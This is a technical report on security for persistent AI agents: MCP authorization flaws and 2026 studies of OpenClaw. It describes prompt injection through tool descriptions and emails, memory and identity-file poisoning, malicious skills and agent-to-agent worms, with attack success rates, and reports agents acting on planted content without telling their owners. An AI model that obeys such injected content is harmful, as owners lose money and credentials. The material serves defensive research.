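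The authorization server now issues an access token for reading mail through this one MCP server, and perhaps a refresh token. The client attaches the access token to every request, but never puts it in the web address. On each call, the MCP server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and that its scope covers the operation. If the agent tries to write a draft, the MCP server should refuse and name the missing permission.

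When one company runs the MCP server and another provides the mailbox, the server needs a second token, from the mail provider, to fetch the messages. Several known flaws arise from how these two grants of access interact.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. In MCP, the deputy can be a connector that links many agents to one outside service, such as a mail provider. The provider identifies the connector by a single fixed ID, whichever agent is using it.

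When the owner first approves the connector, the mail provider may store a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker then registers a client with the connector and sends her a link that starts a new connection. If she clicks it, the mail provider recognises the connector's ID and the cookie and skips the consent page. The connector completes the login and sends a code to the attacker, who can redeem it and read her mail through the connector. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the request and holds the matching secret.

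The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide lists four conditions for this attack: the fixed ID, a connector that lets clients register themselves, the cookie, and a connector that doesn't ask for consent itself. The connector's developer can always remove the last one. The guide requires the connector to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check it before contacting the mail provider. For a new client, the connector must show its own page with the client's name, the permissions and the return address. It must record the approval only after the user gives it, because an attacker's link could otherwise bypass the page.

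### Tokens that work in the wrong place

A connector's developer could avoid managing two tokens by accepting whatever token the agent sends and forwarding it to the mail provider. This is token passthrough, and the MCP specification forbids it.

If the connector doesn't check which service a token was issued for, someone who steals a token from an unrelated service may be able to use it to take data out through the connector. Forwarding tokens also makes the records unreliable, because the connector can't tell which client is calling and the mail provider's log may attribute the request to the wrong program. Request limits and other controls that depend on knowing the caller may also stop working.

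To remedy this, the MCP server must reject any token that the authorization server didn't issue for it. It must also use a separate token for its own calls to the mail provider, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) specifies. Gupta points out in *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* that tokens for one named server have been mandatory since mid-2025, so the requirement was not new in July 2026. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, wrote in September that developers still widely omit both the client's and the server's parts of this rule.

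The July 2026 revision dealt with a related mistake by the client. A persistent agent may have connectors to ten services that use several authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one of those servers can try to trick the client into sending them a code that a legitimate server issued. When they announced the draft revision, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) said that this attack is more common in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers.

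*Authorization* (2026), part of the July version of the Model Context Protocol specification, requires the client to record which authorization server it is about to use. If the response names a server, the client must compare the two names character by character before sending the authorization code anywhere. The client must reject a response without a name if the server advertised that it would include one; otherwise, the client may proceed. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

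The client must also store any registration credentials under the name of the server that issued them. If a connector moves to a new authorization server, the client must register again and must not send its old credentials to the new server.

### Scopes that are too broad

A token for the right server can still grant more access than an agent needs. The joinery owner's agent only needs to read mail, but a poorly designed connector might request permission to send and delete it too.

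An agent's client works with many services and has no special knowledge of email, so it can't easily judge which scopes to request. Under MCP, the client therefore requests the scopes that the server names when it first refuses access. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to contain only what basic use requires, but if a developer lists every permission, clients will request them all. The owner is then protected only if she reads the consent page and the authorization server lets her decline part of the request.

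Permissions can grow in stages. Suppose that after a month the owner wants the agent to prepare replies. The agent tries to create a draft with its read-only token, and the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The client sends the owner back to the consent page and, if she agrees, receives a new token. The specification calls this step-up authorization. She can make a better-informed decision because the request comes with a task she has just set.

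If an agent first needs permission to draft a reply during an overnight background run, the reply has to wait until the user wakes up and grants it. A vendor could avoid the delay by requesting every permission at the start, but the agent would then hold all of them during every night run, even runs that only read data.

The July revision also made the client responsible for accumulating scopes. At each step-up, the client requests the new permission along with those it requested before, so that earlier tasks don't fail. An agent may go through many step-ups in a year, and the procedure has no step for removing permissions it no longer uses, so the vendor or the owner has to review the total from time to time.

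### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Scopes limit what a token permits, but they don't control how the connector describes its tools to the model. Each MCP tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when and how to call it. The owner may approve a connector whose search tool is described as "finds messages that contain a word". A month later, the connector's operator, or someone who has broken into the operator's systems, could add a sentence telling the model to include the text of recent invoices in every search. This form of prompt injection arrives through the tool list and leaves the token, scope and server unchanged.

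To keep its copy of the tool list current, an MCP client can ask the server to notify it of changes, and since July 2026 the server has had to state how long a copy stays fresh. These features ensure that the model receives the latest tool descriptions, which helps an attacker as much as an honest developer.

To detect changes to a tool after approval, the client can store a fingerprint of the tool's name, description and inputs when it is approved. The client compares the fingerprint each time it fetches the tool list. If anything differs, it suspends the tool and shows the owner the old and new text. During a background run, the agent continues without the tool. Harmless corrections would also trigger a suspension, so a vendor that manages many connectors might have its own staff review changes before users see them.

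A fingerprint of a tool's description doesn't cover the code behind the tool, so an operator can change what the server does with the search terms without changing the description. A narrow scope limits the damage. With a local MCP server, the user can stay on a reviewed version and run it in a sandbox. Without a sandbox, the server may have direct access to the whole computer.

### What the stateless design changed

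The change most developers noticed in the July 2026 revision was the removal of sessions and the exchange of messages that opened them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, a client and an MCP server opened a session with that exchange, and the client included the session's number in each later request. Every request had to reach the same copy of the server, or all copies had to share a record of sessions. Each request now carries the details needed to process it, so any copy of the server can answer.

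The main purpose of the change was to make large services easier to run, but it also affects safety in several ways, including how servers send questions to the user. A tool sometimes needs the user's confirmation in the middle of a call, for example before deleting three files. The server used to hold a connection open while it waited for the answer. Now it returns the question as its result, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. This suits a persistent agent, which may have gone idle before its owner replies. The new rules also let a server send a question only while it is handling a request from the client, so an idle connector can't prompt the user.

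Companies often route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint that can block requests. The client must now put the tool's name in the outer part of each message, where a gateway can read it without opening the contents. A company could use this to block a "delete mailbox" tool for all its agents. Servers reject messages whose outer name doesn't match the contents, which prevents a client from disguising one tool as another.

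Removing sessions also created work for developers. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as an unfinished order, now gives the model a reference number to pass back later. The maintainers consider this more useful than a hidden session because the model can carry the number from one tool to another. But the number appears in transcripts and perhaps in the agent's memory, where other people may find it. A server therefore must not accept the number as proof of identity. It should store each order under the user's verified identity and refuse the number from anyone else.

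According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if a client's connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to resend the request under a new number. If the bank connector had already prepared the payment, the repeated request could make it prepare a second one. The connector therefore needs its own way to recognise that both requests are for the same invoice.

The July revision also formally deprecated the older registration method, in which a client registers itself with each authorization server. The maintainers had favoured metadata documents since November 2025. Self-registration still works for servers that don't support the documents, and the maintainers promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so connectors that use it, including those exposed to the confused deputy attack, will remain in service for some time.

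### Access while the owner is away

An access token might last an hour, so the agent uses a refresh token to get a new one before it reads the supplier's email at 2:10. Under the July 2026 text, the client must protect refresh tokens in storage and in transit, and it may request offline access where the authorization server offers it. The client can't assume it will get a refresh token, because the authorization server decides whether to issue one. Without one, the agent stops working when the access token expires, and its vendor needs some way to tell the owner that she has to sign in again.

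A stolen refresh token is more useful to a thief than a stolen access token because it can be used to get new access tokens. Desktop applications and similar clients cannot safely store a permanent secret of their own, so the authorization server must now replace their refresh token at each use, which the March 2025 rules only recommended. If a thief uses a stolen refresh token first, the owner's agent will later present a token that no longer works, and the authorization server can treat that as a sign of theft.

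Token replacement is harder to get right in an agent that runs unattended. If two runs renew the same token at once, the service can mistake this for token theft. If the agent crashes after receiving a new token but before saving it, it loses access. One component should therefore handle renewal for all runs and save each new token before the agent uses it.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* contrasts a token that lasts 24 hours with one that lasts five minutes, and warns that a stolen token keeps working even if the user logs out or changes the password. This is true when the server checks only the token itself. A server that checks the token with the authorization server on every call can immediately detect that it has been revoked, but this adds a request to each call.

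Disconnecting a connector therefore takes more than one step. When the joinery owner presses "disconnect" in the agent's settings, the agent's software may only delete its own copy of the tokens. To end access properly, it also has to tell the authorization server to cancel the refresh token. Even then, an access token that has already been issued may work until it expires. The MCP server's separate token for the mail provider belongs to a different grant, which she may have to remove in her mail account. Cancelling tokens does not delete copies of messages in the agent's memory and files.

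Static keys are worse in this respect because they don't expire by themselves. Trail of Bits explains that many connectors still use them because the services they connect to don't support OAuth, so the user has to supply a key. The user can end that access only by deleting the key at the service.

Access can also outlast its purpose without any theft. Suppose the owner connects her accountant's file store in April so that the agent can collect papers for the annual accounts. The work takes a week, but in October the agent can still open the files. A scope such as "read files" specifies an operation but doesn't limit it to the time needed for the accounts. The vendor could end access when the last scheduled task that uses the connector ends, or ask her every few months whether to keep it, though this adds prompts that she may approve without reading.

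### The user's identity or the agent's own

An agent that acts under its owner's name can open only what the owner can. But the service provider's log may not show whether the owner or the agent deleted a message. At best, it shows the ID of the agent vendor's application, which is the same for all of that vendor's customers.

A company can instead give an agent its own account. The agent's actions then appear under its own name, and an administrator can switch it off without locking out an employee. MCP also supports this arrangement, since a client may request a token on its own behalf. The risk arises when several people use the same agent. If its account can open payroll records and a junior employee asks for a colleague's salary, the agent must check what that employee may see. Otherwise it becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

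A third design records both identities, so a service can identify which agent is acting for which person. The service can then require both to have permission. The combined record is also more useful after an accident.

A February 2026 draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents in companies and public agencies. Access systems would distinguish agents from people, and each agent's actions would be linked to both the agent and a user. The project would also track where an agent's inputs came from, to help decide what the agent may do.

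The paper mostly raises questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Another is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The paper also raises the problem that an agent may combine several sources a user is allowed to see into an answer the user is not allowed to see.

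The proposed answers rely mainly on existing standards. Besides MCP and OAuth, these include SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many services. SCIM could help with revocation by letting a company withdraw an agent's accounts everywhere in one operation.

NIST plans to produce a practice guide with examples built in its laboratories. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors, counts more than 600 formal responses. The first phase covers only cases where an organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use. A later phase might cover agents that belong to individuals, like the joinery owner's.

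### How many connectors follow the rules?

The claim that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth, often repeated in articles about MCP security, comes from Skverer's October 2025 study for Astrix. The finding is weaker than most of these articles suggest.

The Astrix team searched GitHub for projects that looked like MCP servers and found 5,205. They downloaded each project's README and had a language model judge from it whether the project was a real server and which kind of credentials it used. About 30% turned out not to be real servers, which left roughly 3,600.

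About 88% of the servers mentioned credentials. About 53% used static keys or personal tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and for 26.4% the model couldn't identify the credential type. These shares add up to 88%, so they probably don't overlap. If so, OAuth accounts for about 14% of the servers whose credential type the model identified.

The team did not examine the servers' code or try to connect to them. The sample favoured popular projects, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query and the team sorted them by popularity. It also included local servers, which developers should not build around OAuth under the MCP rules. Skverer acknowledges that the model had difficulty with some categories. Astrix sells products that manage this kind of credential and released a free tool for the problem with the study.

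Others have described the figure differently when repeating it. Dumbris (2026), in *Only 8.5% of MCP Servers Use OAuth*, attributes it to a scan that included configuration files and the servers' behaviour while running. In a guide, baeseokjae presents it as the share of servers that implement OAuth 2.1, and calls that standard mandatory for remote servers. The study didn't distinguish between versions of OAuth, and authorization in MCP is optional.

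The study shows only that, in 2025, the instructions for popular open-source MCP servers mentioned static keys about six times as often as OAuth. It can't show how many servers check whom a token is for, or how many clients use PKCE correctly, because READMEs seldom cover either. It also predates the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions. Downloads of MCP's official software kits had reached close to half a billion a month by July 2026, but download counts don't measure how many developers turned authorization on.

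### A checklist for a connector

Little is known about connectors in general, so a developer or cautious buyer has to test each one individually. Each test below should use a trial account.

| Test | What a sound connector and client do |
|---|---|
| Offer the client an authorization server that doesn't advertise PKCE | The client stops |
| Return a login answer that names a different authorization server | The client rejects it before sending the code |
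| Connect a second, unfamiliar client for the same user | The connector asks for consent again and shows the client's name, permissions and return address |
| Connect with permission to read mail, then try to create a draft | The server refuses, and the user sees a request to read mail and write drafts, with nothing else added |
| Present a valid token from another service | The server refuses it |
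| Use a reference number that belongs to another user | The server refuses it |
| Change a tool's description after approval | The client suspends the tool until someone reviews the change |
| Break the connection during a payment request and repeat it | The connector prepares one payment |
| Let the access token expire during a background run | The client renews it, or tells the owner that she must sign in |
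| Disconnect, then try the old tokens | The refresh token fails at once, and the access token fails by its stated expiry |
| Look for the connector in the outside service's own settings after disconnecting | The grant is gone, or the vendor has told the user how to remove it |
| Look up one action in the log | The entry identifies the user, the agent and the run |

### What a valid token cannot show

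A connector could pass all these tests and still carry out the supplier fraud. The agent uses three valid tokens to read the email, edit the supplier list and prepare the payment, each for the kind of work the owner authorized. Each server confirms that the token was issued for that server and has sufficient scope, then accepts the request.

OAuth establishes whether the owner gave this software permission for this kind of operation. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article from the permissions vendor Permit.io, distinguishes this from deciding whether a particular tool call should go ahead, which needs a policy beyond scopes. The joinery firm's telephone check on changed account numbers would be such a policy. The authorization server can't apply it, because the server issued the token before the email arrived and never receives the account number.

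Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. An agent's statement of intent would help an investigator, but it would be poor evidence that the owner wanted the payment, because if the email has deceived the agent, it will report that it is paying the timber supplier.

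## January to July 2026: OpenClaw and the risks of state that persists

The false account number, once saved in the joinery firm's supplier list, would remain there after the run that read the fraudster's email had ended. In the first half of 2026, several research teams measured how easily an attacker can change what an agent has stored. Many used OpenClaw, a free personal agent that became popular in January and whose code anyone can inspect.

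### How OpenClaw spread and how it works

OpenClaw is an open-source program that people install on their own computer and talk to through chat services such as Telegram and Discord. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot in January 2026 because of a trademark dispute, and OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, which are a kind of bookmark and show interest rather than the number of installations.

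A message from the owner reaches an adapter for the chat service, which checks the sender against a list of permitted people. The adapter passes the message to a central program, the gateway, which forwards it to the agent. OpenClaw then sends the text to the language model the owner has chosen. If the model requests a command, another program on the owner's computer compares it with a list of allowed commands, looks up any approval it needs, and runs it. The owner can confine commands to a sandbox. Commands run outside a sandbox have full access to the computer's files and programs.

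OpenClaw stores the agent's personality, its working rules, a description of its owner and its long-term memories in ordinary text files. The program loads these files into the model's context at the start of every session, and the agent can rewrite them as it gets new information. Owners can also install skills from a public registry called ClawHub, some of which include small programs. A timer called the heartbeat starts background runs, in which the agent follows a task list stored in another file.

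### Where the security flaws were

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, people filed 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, each describing one flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 190 of them in February and later extended the study to all 470. They classified each flaw by the part of OpenClaw that contained it and by the stage of an attack at which it would be useful.

| Part of OpenClaw | February (190 advisories) | April (470 advisories) |
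|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Chat adapters | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command filter | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Skills and plugins | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Text the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Other | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |

By April, just over half of the advisories concerned the gateway and the chat adapters, so most of the flaws were conventional software faults in the programs around the model. Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, but that count may understate the problem of indirect prompt injection. Researchers may not report a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, because it is not a fault in OpenClaw's code that its developers can patch. The totals also depend on how many people were looking for flaws.

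In the February data, 13 of the 35 flaws in OpenClaw's chat adapters came from checking a sender's name instead of a permanent account number. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, anyone could change their display name to that of someone on the owner's list, and OpenClaw would accept their messages. Developers fixed this by deleting the code that compared names. They had built adapters for 15 chat services separately, without a shared identity check, and made the same error in many of them.

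The command filter inspected the text of a command to determine which program would run, but an operating system accepts several spellings of the same command. Researchers kept finding spellings that the filter didn't recognise.

For the second classification, Suwansathit and colleagues divided an attack into six stages: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. They took five from an existing catalogue of attack methods and added context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model treats as true without running any code. Chat adapters are useful to an attacker in the first two stages, the gateway in the next three, and the command filter and sandbox in the last two. The researchers made these assignments by judging where each part could be exploited, not by counting attacks.

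The stages help explain how separate flaws combine. Three flaws in the gateway and the program that runs commands, each rated moderate or high, together let an attacker go from a model's tool call to control of the computer without logging in. A developer who rates and repairs each flaw separately can miss such a combination.

### Malicious skills and exposed installations

An attacker doesn't need a software flaw if the owner installs a harmful skill. Someone published a skill on ClawHub that supposedly retrieved data from Yahoo Finance but had no financial functions. Its instructions required the user to first install a helper program, which was malware. The skill was meant to get the agent to pass these instructions to its owner, who might trust them because they came from the agent.

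OpenClaw's command filter would not have stopped this, because the owner would run the program themselves. The harmful code was on other websites, so a scan of the skill's files would have missed it. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that OpenClaw installed skills without checking a signature or fingerprint, and gave a stranger's instructions the same authority as the owner's.

It is hard to tell how common such skills were. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations by two security companies. Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills, and Snyk counted 1,467 malicious payloads. The companies counted different things, and neither total shows how many people installed a harmful skill.

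The number of installations is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues write that people had deployed more than 220,000 copies of OpenClaw, but the headline of the news article they cite refers to copies exposed to the internet. An exposed copy can receive connections from outside, but a stranger can't necessarily control it. Exposure is a concern mainly because the gateway handles those connections, and 54 of the gateway's 121 advisories were rated high or critical in severity.

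### Why stored state changes the risk

If an agent starts each session blank, an injected instruction has to take effect before the session ends. If a persistent agent reads an injected instruction once and stores the result, it can affect every later session that loads it. The attacker doesn't have to send anything else or know when the agent will act.

The harm may also come long after its cause. Suppose the joinery agent saves the false account number in March, and the next invoice from that supplier arrives in June. The log of the June payment would show the agent reading the invoice, looking up the account and preparing the payment, as it should. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know when the agent added the number to the list and which email it came from.

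Deleting the March email wouldn't correct the list. Ding and colleagues warn that the content of a deleted memory can survive in something the agent derived from it, such as a summary. An old summary may also outweigh newer evidence if the agent's search ranks it higher.

Wang and colleagues divide persistent state into three classes, according to what it does for the agent.

| Class | What it contains in OpenClaw | What an attacker can change |
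|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Long-term memories, such as facts and the owner's habits | What the agent believes |
| Identity | The agent's personality and rules, and the owner's profile | Whom the agent trusts and how it behaves |
| Capability | Installed skills, including their programs | What the agent can do |

The model reads memories and identity files as text, so it has a chance to reject suspicious content, but it can run a skill's program without reading the code.

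### Tampering with OpenClaw's files

To compare the three classes, Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to their own Gmail and Stripe accounts, keeping the Stripe payment service in test mode. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing out the owner's passport scan, refunding customers without review, or deleting the agent's own workspace. They tested each of four models on 12 cases without tampering and 76 with it, repeating every case five times. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

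| State altered | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

In one case, the researchers had the agent record that its owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. The agent had asked for confirmation before the tampering, but when they later asked for the usual refunds, it issued them without checking. In another case, they added an attacker's web address to the owner's profile as a backup location. The agent still identified login credentials as sensitive but sent them there because it treated the address as approved.

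Opus 4.6 was much better at rejecting harmful text than harmful code. Attacks in a skill's written instructions succeeded in 3.3% of trials, while those in the skill's program succeeded in every trial. GPT-5.4 sometimes read a program before running it and refused to run it, which lowered the success rate of program attacks to 77.1%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design, not in any particular model. Every model got worse after tampering, but the choice of model also mattered, as false memories and conversation context worked about twice as often against Sonnet 4.5 as against Opus 4.6.

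The researchers planted the false memories and identity changes by sending requests directly to the agent, as its owner would. In half of the knowledge cases, they put false information earlier in the same conversation instead of using the memory file. The experiment therefore shows how much damage altered state can do, but not how often a stranger could alter it.

### One email, with and without the user watching

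In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stranger could plant a false memory with a single email. They set up a real mail server and placed the attacker's message among ordinary ones in the agent's inbox. In a foreground run, the user asked for a mail check and read the agent's reply. In a background run, a timer started the check, and the system decided whether to notify the user.

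The researchers then opened a new session and asked a question to which the false memory was relevant. They counted an attack as a complete success only if the agent stored the information, didn't reveal this in any message the user could see, and was later influenced by it. They trained a language model to write the emails by having it practise on a simulated agent. They used 52 cases for training and 56 others for the test.

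| Model | Stored, background | Stored, foreground | Complete success, background | Complete success, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 94.6% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 51.8% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 98.2% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 96.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

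All six models did worse in background runs than in foreground runs, which the user starts. Most stored the false memory about as often in both, but the user was more likely to see signs of it in the foreground. Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, because it also stored fewer false memories in foreground runs. The contrast was greatest for MiniMax-M2.5, which tended to include its reasoning in its replies and so revealed most of the attacks. An agent that reports only its results is more pleasant to use, but its owner has less chance to notice a false memory.

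The test cases favoured the attacker. The team began with 200 candidates and kept only the 108 in which a false memory, placed directly in OpenClaw's files, changed what GPT-5.4 did. A false memory chosen at random would probably have less effect. However, five simpler, handwritten attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so a vendor that tests its agent only with familiar attacks could wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

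Zhang and colleagues tried four defences. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text for injected instructions, missed about 92% of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still stored the false memory in about 49% of cases. AgentDoG uses trajectory monitoring, which reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. It missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK.

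The last defence was a sentence in the user's request that asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, complete success in the foreground fell from 75% to 1.8%. With Sonnet 4.5 it fell to 19.6%. The only overhead is a longer reply. However, the OpenClaw agent still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, so the user had to notice it in the report and remove it. The tests covered only foreground runs. For a background run, the owner would have to read the report the next day.

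### A mail agent that learns a false address

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* used emails that a trained model had refined. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found that emails often get stored without such refinement, because many memory systems save almost everything that arrives. They studied an office assistant that handles mail and calendar invitations through simulated tools. In one scenario, which resembles the joinery fraud, an email gives a new address for a colleague and the agent remembers it. When the user later asks the agent to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

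The team combined five memory designs with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran 16 scenarios five times for each combination. The agents stored about 98% of the false memories, and these changed later behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

ExpeL, a design that stores past attempts at a task, was the least affected, with rates from 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because the agent treats an earlier attempt as an example rather than an established fact. But ordinary prompt injection worked against ExpeL 92% of the time and almost never against three of the other designs.

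Detection depended heavily on how the emails were worded. When tested as a filter for injected instructions, a ChatGPT model recognised 85% of the emails that gave the agent orders, but only 6% of those that politely stated false facts or made requests. The supplier's email would probably get past such a filter.

### Spread from one agent to another

Stored text can also spread between agents that share a chat channel. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, demonstrated this with three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed so that the developers could fix the problem first. The first agent read a message from the attacker and saved part of it in a file. At its next scheduled run, it read the file and posted the saved text to the shared channel, where a second agent read it and repeated the process.

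The message spread through a chain of three agents in each framework, and through another chain that crossed between frameworks, without anyone having to act after the first message. In some tests, an agent that could only write files and send messages passed the content to one that could run commands, which then did what the attacker wanted.

Zha and Wang found 31 places in the three frameworks where saved text could return to the model. Agents followed this text more often when the framework presented it as part of a user's request than as background information. The frameworks usually presented the task list for scheduled runs as part of a user's request, so designers should protect that list at least as carefully as the files that define the agent's identity.

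Switching off permissions only partly helped. An agent without permission to send messages kept the harmful text but couldn't pass it on, while one without permission to write files could pass it on but didn't keep it. Removing both permissions stopped the attack but also prevented most of the agent's useful work.

The evidence for this kind of spread is weaker than for poisoned memories. The researchers controlled every agent and mostly report whether a chain worked, not how often. They report 100% compliance for the two models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but both are small models that were already old by 2026.

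### What the remedies cost

Recording where each memory came from makes several other defences possible. Torres and colleagues' system, AM-Sentry, uses this information twice. When the agent tries to save something, a language model scores it on features such as its source, whether it could cause harm, and whether it contains instructions. Information from the user gets the most trust, followed by information from colleagues, clients and strangers. When the agent searches its memory, a second check removes entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or come from an unreliable source.

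The strictest saving rules reduced the share of false memories that got through to 15% on average for three of the models. Llama, the smallest model, couldn't apply the rules properly and let 77% through. With the second check added, the complete attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on the other models and about 20% of the time on Llama. In the memory design examined most closely, the agents' answers became slightly less accurate, usually by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, and their choice of tools hardly changed.

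Those drawbacks may be greater in practice. The test covered a simulated five-day working week, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. AM-Sentry also needs extra model calls for saving and searching. At the joinery firm, the fraudster writes from the supplier's real mailbox, so the false account number would receive the trust the supplier has earned. A record of the number's origin would still help the owner find and correct it.

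A stricter rule requires the owner's approval before the agent changes its memory or instruction files. Wang and colleagues tested this by instructing the agent to wait for approval. The share of harmful changes that reached the files fell from 87% to 5% on average. But the share of legitimate changes that did, such as noting a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The agents could not distinguish harmful changes from legitimate ones, so nearly every update had to wait for approval.

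An owner who answered the requests could let the legitimate updates through, but the experiment didn't measure how much time this would take or how often people would approve a harmful update. A designer could reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for changes to identity files, working rules and task lists, which should change less often than memories. However, false facts could still enter the agent's memory.

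Checking actions worked better than adding warnings to the files. Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a checklist to go through before each action, including whether the user intended it and whether it could be undone. The success rate of attacks through false knowledge fell from 89.2% to 17.5%, and that of attacks through identity files from 85.4% to 9.2%. Safety rules in the agent's instructions reduced these rates only to 55.0% and 49.2%. The checklist had to be loaded at the start of every session, because the agent rarely consulted it otherwise. It did little against harmful skills, which still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The researchers suggest code signing, sandboxes and monitoring against harmful skills, but didn't test these measures.

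Zha and Wang propose using software to keep trusted state separate from untrusted state. Their system, RTW-A, labels any file that contains outside text, or text that the model wrote after reading outside content. It blocks changes to the agent's basic instruction files while the agent is running. New entries can join trusted memory only in a fixed format and after a check. An agent can't load a labelled file while it can still take risky actions, and it loses the ability to take them after reading new outside material.

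They prove that untrusted text cannot then be saved, read again and used to trigger a risky action. The proof assumes that the system detects every relevant read and never loses a label, and that the model can't remove labels. RTW-A stopped all the attacks the researchers tried on one of the three frameworks. They report that normal work continued, but give no figures for the effect on speed.

The rules would be hard to apply to a mail agent. Zha and Wang count sending messages and writing to trusted memory as risky actions, and a mail agent does both after reading messages from outside. The joinery agent could read the supplier's email but couldn't update the supplier list unless something outside the model, such as the owner or a separate check, approved the new number. That delay is worthwhile for a bank account, but requiring it for a note that a customer prefers oak would make the memory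 much less convenient.

Separating memories by subject can also prevent harm that involves no attacker. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that true memories can cause harm when an agent retrieves them for the wrong task. For example, a note that the user is impatient might make the agent choose less careful settings in an unrelated job. In the paper's tests, such errors in tool calls rose from 5.1% without memory to over 50% with it.

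*Beyond Similarity* introduces MemGate, a small filter that judges whether a memory suits the current request before the model sees it. On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the rate at which information leaked from one area of the user's life into another from 27.0% to 3.5%. The agent's score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter did not reduce leaks by discarding useful memories. Completely separate memory stores would be simpler, but the user would have to repeat any information that several tasks need.

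Expiry would limit how long a false memory can do harm. None of these experiments measured the drawbacks of expiry, which depend on what the agent forgets. A temporary delivery address could disappear after a week without trouble. If a supplier's account number expired every three months, the owner would have to confirm many correct numbers to catch a false one. Expiry would also not prevent harm that occurs before the memory expires, such as the joinery firm's payment at six in the morning.

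Rollback means returning the agent's state to an earlier version. The simplest method is to restore a copy of all the files from before the attack, but this also removes everything the agent has correctly learned since. A more precise rollback would remove only the false memory and whatever the agent derived from it, which is possible only if the system recorded what came from each memory. Neither method can recover a payment or an email that has already gone out. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability among the systems they surveyed. Across 435 works, they found more research on collecting and retrieving state than on controlling or repairing it.

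### Do the findings apply to hosted products?

Most of the 470 advisories concern OpenClaw's own code and reveal little about hosted products, where the vendor runs the agent on its own servers. Some of the causes could still recur in those products. For example, a vendor that builds dozens of connectors separately could repeat the mistake with display names in each one.

The risk from a skill depends more on where its code runs. If the vendor runs the skill in a sandbox, the code can't delete files from the owner's computer, but it could still misuse any data or connector that the sandbox can reach. A skill that persuades the owner to install malware would work in either kind of product.

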